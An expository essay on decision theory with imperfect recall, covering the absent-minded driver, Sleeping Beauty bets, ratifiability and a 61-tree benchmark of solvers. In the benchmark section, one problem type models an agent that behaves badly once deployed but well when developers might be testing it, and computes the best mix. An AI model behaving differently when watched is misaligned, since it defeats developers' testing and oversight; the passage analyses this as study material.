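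Demski's arguments work best against someone choosing a procedure to build into an agent, which the hitchhiker in town isn't doing. He can agree that he would have wanted to be the kind of person who pays, and that by the standards of a theory that recommends refusing, people still in the desert should abandon it. He can still ask why that gives him a reason to pay now. Demski's best reply is that if the driver predicts reliably, almost no hitchhiker who would refuse to pay reaches town. The ex ante standard has a more modest advantage for Wei Dai's purposes. Given a finished decision tree, it assigns a value to every policy, and even people who reject its recommendations can agree on those values.

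### How hard the maximum is to find

The polynomials so far had one or two unknowns, but a general procedure has to handle any polynomial. The translation from trees to polynomials also works in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of maximising 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz* when each variable lies between 0 and 1. One tree for this problem begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the player passes through the information set for *x* twice and the one for *y* once, and gets 4 for answering yes every time. On tails, the player passes through the sets for *x*, *y* and *z* once each, and gets −6 for answering yes every time. All other leaves pay 0. The best policy is to answer yes at *x* and *y* and no at *z*, for a value of 2. A fast method for solving every tree would therefore also solve every problem of this form.

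With perfect recall, one can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some power of the tree's size. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given target value is NP-hard. This makes it at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that the problem is already hard for trees of depth 3 with a single information set. It is also hard without absentmindedness, for trees of depth 4 with two actions at each information set.

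A game of that last kind shows why this is difficult. Chance picks one condition from a long list. Each condition concerns three yes-or-no questions and excludes one of the eight possible sets of answers. The player then answers the three questions in turn, without knowing which condition chance picked or what else it has answered, and gets 1 if the answers meet the condition. Each question is one information set, so a policy that doesn't randomise must give it the same answer wherever it comes up. The value reaches 1 only if some set of answers to all the questions on the list meets every condition, and finding out whether such a set exists is a standard hard problem. The player can't settle the questions one at a time, because the best answer to each depends on the answers to others. With 100 questions, there are about 10³⁰ policies that don't randomise to compare.

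The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Tewolde and colleagues state that for any fixed error below 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish trees in which some policy reaches a target from trees in which every policy falls short of it by at least that error. In the game with the conditions, random answers succeed 7/8 of the time, which is 1/8 below a perfect score.

The best probabilities can also be irrational, which complicates exact answers. Suppose a driver faces three junctions, with a payoff of 1 at the second and third exits and 0 everywhere else. The value is *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²(1 − *p*) = *p* − *p*³, which is highest at *p* = 1/√3. No finite decimal or ratio of whole numbers equals this probability, although every utility in the tree is 0 or 1. The exact version of the target question belongs to a class of problems about whether some real numbers satisfy a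 set of polynomial equations and inequalities. That class contains all of NP, and nobody knows whether it is larger.

The practical fallback is to look for a first-order optimum, a policy at which the slopes of *U* give no direction of improvement. These are also the ratifiable policies of a causal agent who uses thirding. A program can find one by starting from any policy and repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to raise the value. For the driver without lights, this always leads to the best policy, because *p* = 2/3 is his only first-order optimum.

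A program that follows the slope uphill can go badly wrong in the green rooms. The value there is 6*q*¹⁸ − 26*q*², where *q* is each copy's probability of accepting the deal. Below about *q* = 0.955 the slope is negative, so a program that starts there moves down to *q* = 0, which means refusing the deal. A program that starts above that point climbs to *q* = 1, which means accepting a deal worth −$20. A random starting point leads to the wrong answer about 4.5% of the time. In Wei Dai's coordination problem, a program that starts with *a* = *b* moves both probabilities to one half and stays there, where the policy is worth $10 instead of $20.

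### A benchmark of 61 trees

Until recently, people analysed such problems mostly by hand. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a set of computer-generated problems and used 61 of them to compare solution methods. The trees are of three types and range from about a thousand nodes to more than twenty million.

The first type models the developers who test an agent in simulation before deploying it. In the simplest example, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well, but gets 0 if it behaves badly in a test. The developers test it with probability 4/5, at most twice. If they make that choice afresh before each test, and the agent behaves well with probability *g*, its value is

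(10 − 9*g*) × [1/5 + 4/5 × *g* × (1/5 + 4/5 × *g*)]

This is highest at about *g* = 0.55, where it is 2.43. Always behaving badly (*g* = 0) is worth 2 and is also a first-order optimum, so a program that starts very close to it will stop there. The larger problems of this type have several test scenarios and several rounds of deployment.

In the second type, the agent searches a network for groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and has to forget everyone who turns out unsuitable. This resembles Battleship in which the player remembers hits but not misses. The third type consists of random trees between 4 and 15 levels deep, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

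Tewolde and colleagues tested eight methods. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the global maximum and, if it finishes, guarantees a solution within a small tolerance of it. The other seven look for first-order optima. Three of these belong to the gradient descent family, but here they move the policy a short step up the slope instead of down. The user has to choose the step size.

The remaining four are versions of regret matching, a method from game theory that needs no step size. At each information set, the program keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, measured using the slopes. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. For the driver, starting from *p* = 0.5, the next four values of *p* are 1, 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66, the last of which is close to 2/3. A variant called RM+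 resets negative totals to zero after each round, and "predictive" variants also estimate the next slope from the last one. One pass down the tree and one pass up give all the slopes, in time proportional to the tree's size.

Each run ended when the policy met the first-order optimality conditions to within 10⁻⁶, after 6,000 rounds, or after four hours (twelve for three of the largest search problems). Every method except Gurobi started from twelve random policies, and the published figures are medians. Regret matching needed no tuning, whereas two of the gradient methods used the best of four step sizes on each problem and the third, AMSGrad, used the best of 27 settings.

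| Method | Converged | Matched the best value found | Average rank for convergence (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% | 4.24 |
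| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% | 3.99 |

Gurobi failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Where it did finish, it was much slower than RM+. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes, while RM+ found a policy with the same value in one second. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes and ordinary gradient descent took 45 minutes.

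Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms the usual methods, often by orders of magnitude. The figures support this well for ordinary gradient descent, but less well for AMSGrad, which converged on more problems than any version of regret matching and was faster on some of the largest, though only with the best of its 27 settings. Regret matching has a clearer advantage over AMSGrad in the value of the policies it finds.

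A problem can be easier than its node count suggests. The tree for the green rooms has 262,148 leaves, more than Gurobi could handle in most of the benchmark, but its polynomial has only one unknown and two terms. A modeller who notices that the copies are interchangeable can solve the problem by hand.

How far a first-order optimum falls short matters more for a rule that promises the best policy. In the published examples where Gurobi finished, the first-order methods had reached the true maximum. Gurobi ran out of time on three random trees with between 24,000 and 42,000 nodes, but the policies it had found by then were worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, compared with the best reported medians of 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65 for the other methods. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both converge to a policy that is arbitrarily bad compared with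 the best one.

Someone solving a single tree can reduce this risk by trying many random starts and keeping the best result. Copies that solve the tree separately must also use the same starts. Otherwise, in Wei Dai's coordination problem, one copy's program could settle on "A on 1, B on 2" while the other's settles on the reverse, and both would return A.

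## Choosing at the node with beliefs about which copy one is

None of the methods in that benchmark uses the probability that the driver is at the first junction, although a driver deciding at a junction would naturally begin with that probability.

A procedure for deciding at a node combines a theory of self-locating belief with a theory of choice. Both theories require an assumed policy because, in problems like the absent-minded driver, the chance of being at the second junction depends on what the driver does at the first. The agent therefore assumes that it follows some policy, works out its beliefs, and checks whether the policy is ratifiable, meaning that, given those beliefs, following it is the right choice under the theory of choice.

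### Four ways to decide at a junction

Suppose the driver expects to drive on with probability 2/3. A thirder then gives the first junction a probability of 3/5 and the second 2/5. If he is also a causal decision theorist, he holds his behaviour at the other junction fixed and compares

exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

If the driver expects to drive on with probability *p*, driving on now is worth (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*) more than exiting, a formula that also appears in Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*. The difference is zero when *p* is 2/3, so neither act looks better and that policy is ratifiable. No other policy is ratifiable, because the difference is positive when *p* is below 2/3 and negative when it is above.

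An evidential thirder changes his behaviour at both junctions together, so he maximises 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), the formula from Armstrong's first attempt, and drives on with probability 0.53. Schwarz (2008) calculates in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver expects about 1.67 at a junction under this policy. He would expect 1.60 if he drove on with probability 2/3, although that policy has a higher expected payoff per trip.

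An evidential double halver gives each whole trip the same probability it had at the start, because every trip includes a junction, so reaching one rules out no trips. His expected payoff is still 4*p* − 3*p*², as it was in the bar, and he maximizes it by driving on with probability 2/3.

A causal halver also needs to divide the probability of a trip between the junctions on it. Piccione and Rubinstein's Z-consistency rule divides it equally. At *p* = 2/3, the driver's probability of being at the first junction is 1/3 from trips that end there plus 1/3 from trips that reach both, or 2/3 in all. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so he departs from the plan. His only ratifiable policy is to drive on with probability 0.74.

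| Theory of choice | Beliefs | Chance of driving on | Expected payoff at a junction | Average payoff per trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Thirding | 0.67 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Double halving | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Causal | Halving (Z-consistency) | 0.74 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

Naming the theories does not fully determine the calculation. Two of the four combinations give the same solution here, but in a later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz finds that all four give different solutions.

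### The exchange of 1997

Piccione and Rubinstein called thirding "consistency" and justified it by long-run frequencies. If the driver makes the trip repeatedly, the probability he assigns to being at the first junction should equal the share of his junction visits that are to the first. They thought Z-consistency was reasonable too and said they had no firm view about which definition was right.

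Their driver reconsiders his plan for both junctions at once, but keeps the beliefs that came from the original plan. If he believes he is at the first junction with probability α, he now wants to drive on with probability (7α − 3)/(6α), or never if that is negative. With α = 3/5 this is 1/3, half the 2/3 he planned. He would keep to his plan only if he were certain he was at the first junction.

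They then looked for a policy that survives this kind of reconsideration when the beliefs come from the policy itself. The only one is to drive on with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19 per trip. Schwarz thinks holding α fixed is a mistake, because a driver who considers exiting more often should also think it less likely that he has already passed a junction. Letting α vary with the policy gives 0.53 instead of 4/9. In both versions, the driver uses thirding and expects to do the same at each junction, so a mechanical procedure that combines these assumptions must also specify whether the beliefs change with the policy being considered.

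In discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, Piccione and Rubinstein also developed a way to avoid the conflict. The driver treats himself at the other junction as a "twin-self" who will follow the original policy whatever he does now. This is the causal calculation with thirding, and they proved that every policy with the highest ex ante value passes its test. They weren't sure that this settled the matter. They saw some appeal both in assuming that the other self's behaviour is fixed and in assuming that it changes too, but thought neither assumption was right in every case.

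In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued for the causal view. A driver at one junction controls only what he does there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed. He should also expect to make the same choice at both junctions, because he reasons the same way at each. Only continuing with probability 2/3 satisfies both conditions, and this is also the best plan he could make in advance. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, they say that this agreement between planning and action holds generally.

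Schwarz objects that if the driver is certain he would drive on with probability 2/3 at the other junction, every choice at this junction has an expected payoff of 8/5. He then has no reason to choose 2/3 over anything else, and it is unclear why he should expect to choose it at the other junction. The same difficulty arises for randomised equilibria in game theory. Ratifiability tests a policy the agent already has in mind, but doesn't explain how the agent reaches it.

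The indifference can also cost the driver money. Suppose he must buy a coin at a junction to carry out the plan. Exiting and driving on both seem to be worth 8/5 without the coin, so he won't pay a cent for it. But the plan is worth 4/3, and the best policy without a coin is worth only 1.

### What halving has to mean

In a 2008 draft subtitled "no paradox for halfers", Schwarz argues that the calculation that gives 0.53 assumes thirding in two places. It sets the probability of being at the first junction to 1/(1 + *p*), and it assumes that a driver who is at the first junction will drive on with probability *p*.

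A halfer of the kind Schwarz has in mind rejects that second assumption, harmless as it seems. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each junction. Half of his trips end at the first exit, and half reach both junctions. The halfer divides the second half equally between its two junctions, so his probability of being at the first junction is 3/4. If he then learns that he is there, the probability that his coin will send him on is only 1/4 ÷ 3/4, or 1/3. With both assumptions replaced, the evidential calculation gives 4*p* − 3*p*², which recovers 2/3 as the best value of *p*.

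This is an awkward belief to hold about a fair coin that he hasn't yet tossed. It follows David Lewis's treatment of Sleeping Beauty, in which Beauty becomes more confident of heads when she learns that this is her first waking, unlike a double halver. The two kinds of halfer agree about the driver because he doesn't know which junction he is at, and the evidential calculation uses only the probabilities of whole trips.

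Halving rules can disagree in the green rooms. One rule that agrees with Lewis's favours a world according to the share of its observers who have one's evidence. That share is 18 out of 20 on heads and 2 out of 20 on tails, so a copy that follows this rule assigns heads a probability of 90%, just as a thirder does. This rule leads the copies to accept the deal worth −$20 when it is combined with evidential decision theory. A formal rule therefore has to specify double halving, because "halving" alone allows both answers.

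The dispute about beliefs continues without reference to choice. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty has dreams. While dreaming, she assigns heads a probability of one half, but she assigns it less than that once she updates on having been woken. Ackermans derives this using only principles that Lewis's followers accept.

### Two bets on Beauty's coin

In 2010, the philosopher Rachael Briggs argued that the right self-locating beliefs depend on the right theory of choice, so that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists should favour halving. Part of the argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives the stakes of these bets with an adjustable margin, set to $1 here.

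On Sunday, before the coin toss, Beauty can take a bet that pays her $17 on heads and costs her $14 on tails, for an average gain of $1.50. She then wakes once on heads and twice on tails. At each waking, she can take another bet that costs her $19 on heads and pays her $6 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands (17 − 19 on heads, −14 + 12 on tails).

An evidential thirder accepts every bet. On waking, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also expects to win the $6 twice, for a total of $12, if the coin landed tails. She would lose $19 if it landed heads, so she values the bet at (−19 + 2 × 12)/3 = +$1.67.

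Piccione and Rubinstein had argued against Z-consistency with a different bet. In their example, as in Sleeping Beauty, chance determines whether the decision maker acts once (heads) or twice (tails). The bet wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on each of the two occasions on tails. They called this "a sort of money pump", though the decision maker still wins half the time. Adding an earlier bet that wins $1.60 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads would make it a Dutch book, with a certain loss of 40 cents.

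The table shows what each waking bet seems to be worth on Sunday, to someone who would take it at every waking, and then on waking, under each combination.

| Point of view | Lose $19 on heads, win $6 per waking on tails | Win $1.10 on heads, lose $1 per waking on tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday | −$3.50 | −$0.45 |
| Evidential, double halving | −$3.50 | −$0.45 |
| Causal, thirding | −$2.33 | −$0.30 |
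| Evidential, thirding | **+$1.67** | −$0.97 |
| Causal, halving | −$6.50 | **+$0.05** |

An evidential double halver gets exactly the Sunday figures. A causal thirder gets those figures divided by 1.5, the expected number of wakings, so she accepts and refuses the same bets. Both count the second waking on tails once, the double halver in the payoff and the causal thirder in the probability. An evidential thirder counts it in both places, and a causal halver counts it in neither. Each of these two accepts a bet that loses money on average.

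### The policies that each pair accepts

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer turned this pattern into a general result in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022). As Cooper and colleagues restate it for a problem with one information set and exact copies, a policy π is ratifiable under causal decision theory with thirding if and only if, for every action *a*,

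slope of *U* at π in the direction of *a* ≤ 0

*U* is again the ex ante value, and moving in the direction of *a* means choosing *a* slightly more often at every choice point in the information set. The causal thirder therefore accepts exactly the first-order optima, where no small change raises *U*, counting only effects proportional to the size of the change.

The proof depends on what happens when the agent chooses *a* slightly more often everywhere. If the extra probability is ε, the chance that this makes a difference at one particular choice point is proportional to ε. The chance that it does so at two is proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. So the slope is a sum of separate effects. Each choice point contributes the gain from changing the act there alone, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent reaches it. A causal agent calculates the same gains, and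 a thirder weights them by the same expected numbers after dividing by their total. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* expresses this for each action as

rate of change of *U* with the probability of *a* = expected number of visits × causal value of *a* with thirding beliefs

For the driver, the expected number of visits is 1 + *p*. At a junction, driving on is worth (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*) more than exiting. Multiplying this difference by 1 + *p* gives 4 − 6*p*, the slope of 4*p* − 3*p*².

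Every ex ante best policy is ratifiable, because the slope can't be positive in any direction at the highest point. This means Aumann, Hart and Perry's two conditions have a solution even if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1, which answers another of Schwarz's objections. At *p* = 1/2, exiting and driving on are both worth 2 at a junction, and 1/2 is also the ex ante best policy.

For evidential decision theory with double halving, the corresponding result covers changes of any size. A policy is ratifiable if and only if the behaviour at each information set gives the highest ex ante value, given the behaviour at all the others. Double halving divides the value of the relevant histories by the probability of reaching the information set at least once. The agent's behaviour at that set can't affect this probability, so dividing by it doesn't change which behaviour is best. An evidential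 thirder instead divides by the expected number of visits, which for the driver depends on his choice.

Every ex ante best policy passes the evidential test with double halving, and every policy that passes that test also passes the causal test with thirding. At least one policy therefore passes both tests if the agent can randomise. In a tree with only one information set, such as the driver's, only ex ante best policies pass the evidential test with double halving.

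*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* has an example in which all three standards differ. The player picks left, centre or right. If she picks left, she picks again without knowing that she has already picked. At a second information set, she picks X or Y. She gets 5 for the sequence (left, right, X), 1 for (right, Y), and 0 for every other sequence.

| Policy | Ex ante value | Causal with thirding | Evidential with double halving |
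| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre, X | 0 | Ratifiable | Not ratifiable |
| Right, Y | 1 | Ratifiable | Ratifiable |
| Left or right with equal chance, X | 5/4 | Ratifiable | Ratifiable |

A causal player who expects to pick centre and X sees no gain from a single departure, because getting the 5 requires both a left and a right. An evidential player sees that randomising between left and right whenever she reaches the first information set would be worth 5/4. But if she expects to pick right and Y, she would have to change her behaviour at both information sets to do better, and the test covers changes at only one set at a time.

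### Two wakings with three acceptable answers

A causal thirder has more than one ratifiable policy in the green rooms problem, and also in a much simpler one. Suppose an agent wakes twice, forgets the first waking before the second, and chooses *a* or *b* each time. It gets 2 if it chooses *a* both times, 1 if it chooses *b* both times, and 0 otherwise. The halving and thirding beliefs agree here because the agent wakes twice whatever it does, so both give each waking a probability of one half.

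If the agent chooses *a* with probability *p* at each waking, the ex ante value is 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)². If a causal agent expects to follow this policy at the other waking, it assigns a value of 2*p* to choosing *a* now and 1 − *p* to choosing *b* now.

| Chance of choosing *a* | Value of choosing *a* now | Value of choosing *b* now | Ex ante value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
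| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three policies are ratifiable. An agent that expects to choose *b* at the other waking should choose *b* now, since a single *a* would prevent a match. The policy in the middle row, *p* = 1/3, has the lowest ex ante value of any policy. Changing *p* by ε in either direction raises the value by 3ε², but the first-order test doesn't detect this gain because the slope at *p* = 1/3 is zero.

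An evidential double halver facing the same problem always chooses *a*. If the agent instead sees a red light at the first waking and a blue one at the second, the wakings belong to different information sets. If it chooses *a* with probability *r* on red and *s* on blue, the value is 2*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* a third of the time under both lights all pass the evidential test. Causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with double halving accept the same policies whenever no path passes through the same information set twice, so the evidential agent loses its advantage here once it can tell the wakings apart.

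One could add an instruction to follow the best ratifiable policy. For either pair, however, that is always the ex ante best policy, so the beliefs would no longer help to select it. The policy would also be no easier to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that, for both pairs, deciding whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard.

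### A defence of the pair that loses money

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that Briggs's bets are not a good objection to being an evidential thirder. It also defends combining evidential decision theory with the rule that compares shares of observers and gives 90% in the green rooms.

DiGiovanni first asks which acts are available to Beauty. If she can commit herself on Sunday, when she has nothing to update on yet, she sees that all the bets together guarantee a loss and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she has to decide about the second bet on waking, with the beliefs she has then. She thinks that tails is likely and that her choice settles what she does at any other waking. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday, because a world in which the coin landed the other way no longer exists for her to care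 about.

This doesn't remove the loss. If Beauty can't commit herself and foresees what she will do on waking, she still does better to take the Sunday bet. The waking bets will lose her $3.50 on average whatever she does on Sunday, and the Sunday bet gains $1.50. She therefore knowingly accepts a sure loss of $2, and she would pay up to $3.50 to prevent herself from taking the waking bets. DiGiovanni can accept all of this. On his view, it shows that she would benefit from being able to commit herself, but her waking choice is still not a mistake.

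DiGiovanni also considers Paul Christiano's complaint about double counting. Suppose a mathematical statement seems as likely to be true as false, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Christiano thinks the agent should now bet as if the statement were 99% likely. But suppose the agent is one of many copies, each with its own calculator, and cares about their combined winnings. If the statement is true, 99 times as many copies see this report as if it is false. An evidential agent that has updated to odds of 99 to 1 then multiplies the stakes by 99 again, and will bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1. DiGiovanni replies that belief and influence are separate considerations. If a world is probable and also contains many agents whose choices are correlated with one's own, he sees no objection in principle to counting both facts.

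He next argues that double halving doesn't always satisfy the ex ante standard either. The proof that it does when combined with evidential decision theory assumes that the agents who act alike are exactly those with the same evidence, and that the agent cares equally about what each of them receives. He cites an example by Conitzer in which the first assumption fails and the evidential double halver accepts a Dutch book.

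Such a case can arise if Beauty's rooms are painted red or blue. On heads she wakes once, in a red or a blue room with equal chance, and on tails she wakes once in each. She is sure to see red on tails but has an even chance of seeing it on heads, so a double halver who sees red gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she thinks she would choose the same in a blue room, since the colour makes no difference to the bet, the waking bet again looks worth +$1.67, so she accepts it and loses $2 for certain. She avoids this loss if she holds her behaviour in the other colour of room fixed, as the formal definition requires. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to her only if she treats her choices as linked within an information set and nowhere else.

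Finally, DiGiovanni argues that these bets give people a reason to reject thirding only if they accept evidential decision theory and care about every copy. He finds it strange that someone's view of how the coin probably landed should depend on their values or their decision theory. He thinks beliefs should be judged by their own standards, and that there are good arguments for thirding by those standards. In one of these arguments, "I" is a point of view that could equally well have belonged to any observer in the world, so I was more likely to exist in a world with more observers.

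Someone could accept this last argument and still want their choices on waking to match the best plan made on Sunday. The bets count against combining thirding with evidential decision theory, but they don't show which of the two to give up. A person with independent reasons for thirding could take the bets as evidence against evidential decision theory, and a causal thirder refuses Briggs's second bet. DiGiovanni finds evidential decision theory appealing for separate reasons, so he keeps both views and gives up the requirement that choices on waking match the plan.

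## Copies and predictors that match the agent only in part

The results for causal thirders and evidential double halvers assume exact copies. But most predictors make mistakes, and people who think alike sometimes choose differently, so a general procedure needs a way to describe a partial match.

### A perfect copy and a perfect opposite

In *Correlated decision making*, Armstrong splits a partial correlation into perfect ones. If a predictor guesses correctly with probability *q*, he treats the prediction as a perfect copy of the choice with probability *q* and as its perfect opposite with probability 1 − *q*. If the full opaque box holds *M* dollars, the two choices in Newcomb's problem are then worth

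one box: *q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *qM*

both boxes: *q* × 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × (*M* + 1,000) = 1,000 + (1 − *q*)*M*

With the usual million, taking one box is better if *q* is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. Cooperation between twins in the prisoner's dilemma requires a much closer match. If the twins choose alike with probability *q*, a twin expects 3*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q* from defecting, so she should cooperate only if *q* is above 5/6.

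This split works only if the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. Suppose a predictor recognises 90% of the people who take one box but only 60% of those who take both. It fills the opaque box for 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. A mixture of copy and opposite can't produce those figures, because its two percentages always add up to 100. A predictor that copies the choice half the time and otherwise fills the box with probability 0.8 does produce them.

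### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues replace the single accuracy figure with a function. They call any part of the world whose behaviour may vary with the agent's policy a dependant. It can be a twin, a predictor or the agent's own body. Their decision problem consists of:

- a set of states, some of which end the problem and carry utilities, with probabilities for the starting state
- a finite set of actions
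- a number of dependants, with one dependant assigned to each state that doesn't end the problem
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action
- a dependence function *F* for each dependant, which gives its action probabilities as a function of the agent's policy.

The agent chooses a policy, and the dependence functions turn it into a policy for each dependant. At each state, the dependant assigned to that state draws an action from its policy, and the transition probabilities determine the next state. This continues until the problem ends. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones.

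The agent affects the outcome only through its dependants. With two actions, a policy is a single probability *p*, and an exact copy has the dependence function *F*(*p*) = *p*. The agent's own body usually has this function too. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time, the body takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability

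*F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

The ex ante value is 1,000,000 × (0.25 + 0.5*p*) + 1,000 × (1 − *p*). Always taking one box is worth $750,000 and always taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

### Two models of the same predictor

A causal agent needs more than this function, because it evaluates an act by what the act causes from each position the agent might be in. Cooper and colleagues therefore look for an equivalent problem in which the predictor runs simulations of the agent. Causal decision theory with thirding then applies as it does to exact copies.

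Their model for the 75% predictor uses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent and copies its choice. On heads, it runs no simulation and decides at random whether to fill the box. Armstrong's split suggests another model, in which the predictor always simulates the agent but does the opposite of what the simulation chose a quarter of the time. The two models give the same dependence function:

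copy or fair coin: 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

copy or opposite: 0.75 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

They give a thirder different beliefs, however.

| | Copy or opposite | Copy or fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of copies, including the real agent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Probability of being the simulation | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Gain from taking one box if simulated | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
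| Loss from taking one box if real | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Overall advantage of taking one box | $249,500 | $332,667 |

A simulated choice matters more in the coin model because the predictor always follows it. Both overall advantages equal the ex ante advantage of $499,000 divided by the expected number of copies, so the models give different sizes for the advantage of taking one box but must give it the same sign. If the predictor runs a hundred simulations and copies or reverses only the first, the advantage falls to $499,000 ÷ 101, or about $4,941, but stays positive.

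A causal halver's decision, unlike a thirder's, can depend on whether the modeller uses the opposite model or the coin model. If she divides her credence equally between the copies within each possible history, her probability of being the simulation is 1/2 in the opposite model and 1/4 in the coin model. Suppose the opaque box can hold only $2,500, so the ex ante advantage of taking one box is $250. She values this advantage at +$125 in the opposite model but at ¼ × $2,500 − ¾ × $1,000 = −$125 in the coin model, so she takes one box in the first and both boxes in the second.

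### What simulations can reproduce

Suppose a dependant takes *N* independent samples of the agent's action and then acts according to a rule that may involve chance. Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function can arise this way exactly when it can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients and degree at most *N*. The function 0.25 + 0.5*p* qualifies because it equals 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), where *p* and 1 − *p* are the probabilities of the two actions.

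The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) does not qualify, although it is a polynomial and stays between 0 and 1. It describes a dependant that always cooperates if the agent cooperates half the time, and never cooperates if the agent always defects. A dependant working from *N* samples must therefore defect whenever all of them are defections. But an agent that cooperates half the time produces *N* defections with probability 1/2*ᴺ*, so the dependant would sometimes defect when it should always cooperate. With two actions, a polynomial qualifies if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the agent randomises, or if it is constant at 0 or 1.

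The earlier theorem for exact copies also holds here with a suitable polynomial, so the causal thirder's ratifiable policies are again the first-order optima. These include every best policy but may include others.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues show this with identical twins, Theodora and Dorothea, who have been caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a sleeping drug and faces the choice twice, with no memory of the first occasion. She counts as defecting if she defects either time. Dorothea's payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 and Theodora's cooperation raises it by 3.

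Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does, but she is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Dorothea can treat each awakening as a vote among three simulations of herself. Theodora follows the majority with probability 5/6 and goes against it otherwise. Since both awakenings must end in cooperation, Dorothea's ex ante value is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)².

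There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so by thirding she has a 6/7 chance of being simulated. A simulated vote matters only if the other two votes on that awakening are split. It then helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening. The causal advantage of cooperating is

6/7 × 4*F*(*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) − 1/7 × 2

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Theodora's chance on each awakening | Dorothea's average payoff | Ratifiable? |
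| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19, the highest possible | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | No |

If Dorothea expects always to defect, no single simulated vote can change the majority, so she sees only the cost of cooperating. The same reasoning rules out always cooperating. She is indifferent at 0.36 and 0.88, where the cost and benefit of cooperating balance. As in the problem with two wakings, both the best and the worst policies pass the causal test.

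### Dependences that are not polynomials

In another version, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If her policy is to cooperate with probability *p*, she cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1), so she cooperates both times with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Dorothea's ex ante value is 2 + (0.8*p* + 0.1), so her best policy is always to cooperate. The square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces Theodora exactly.

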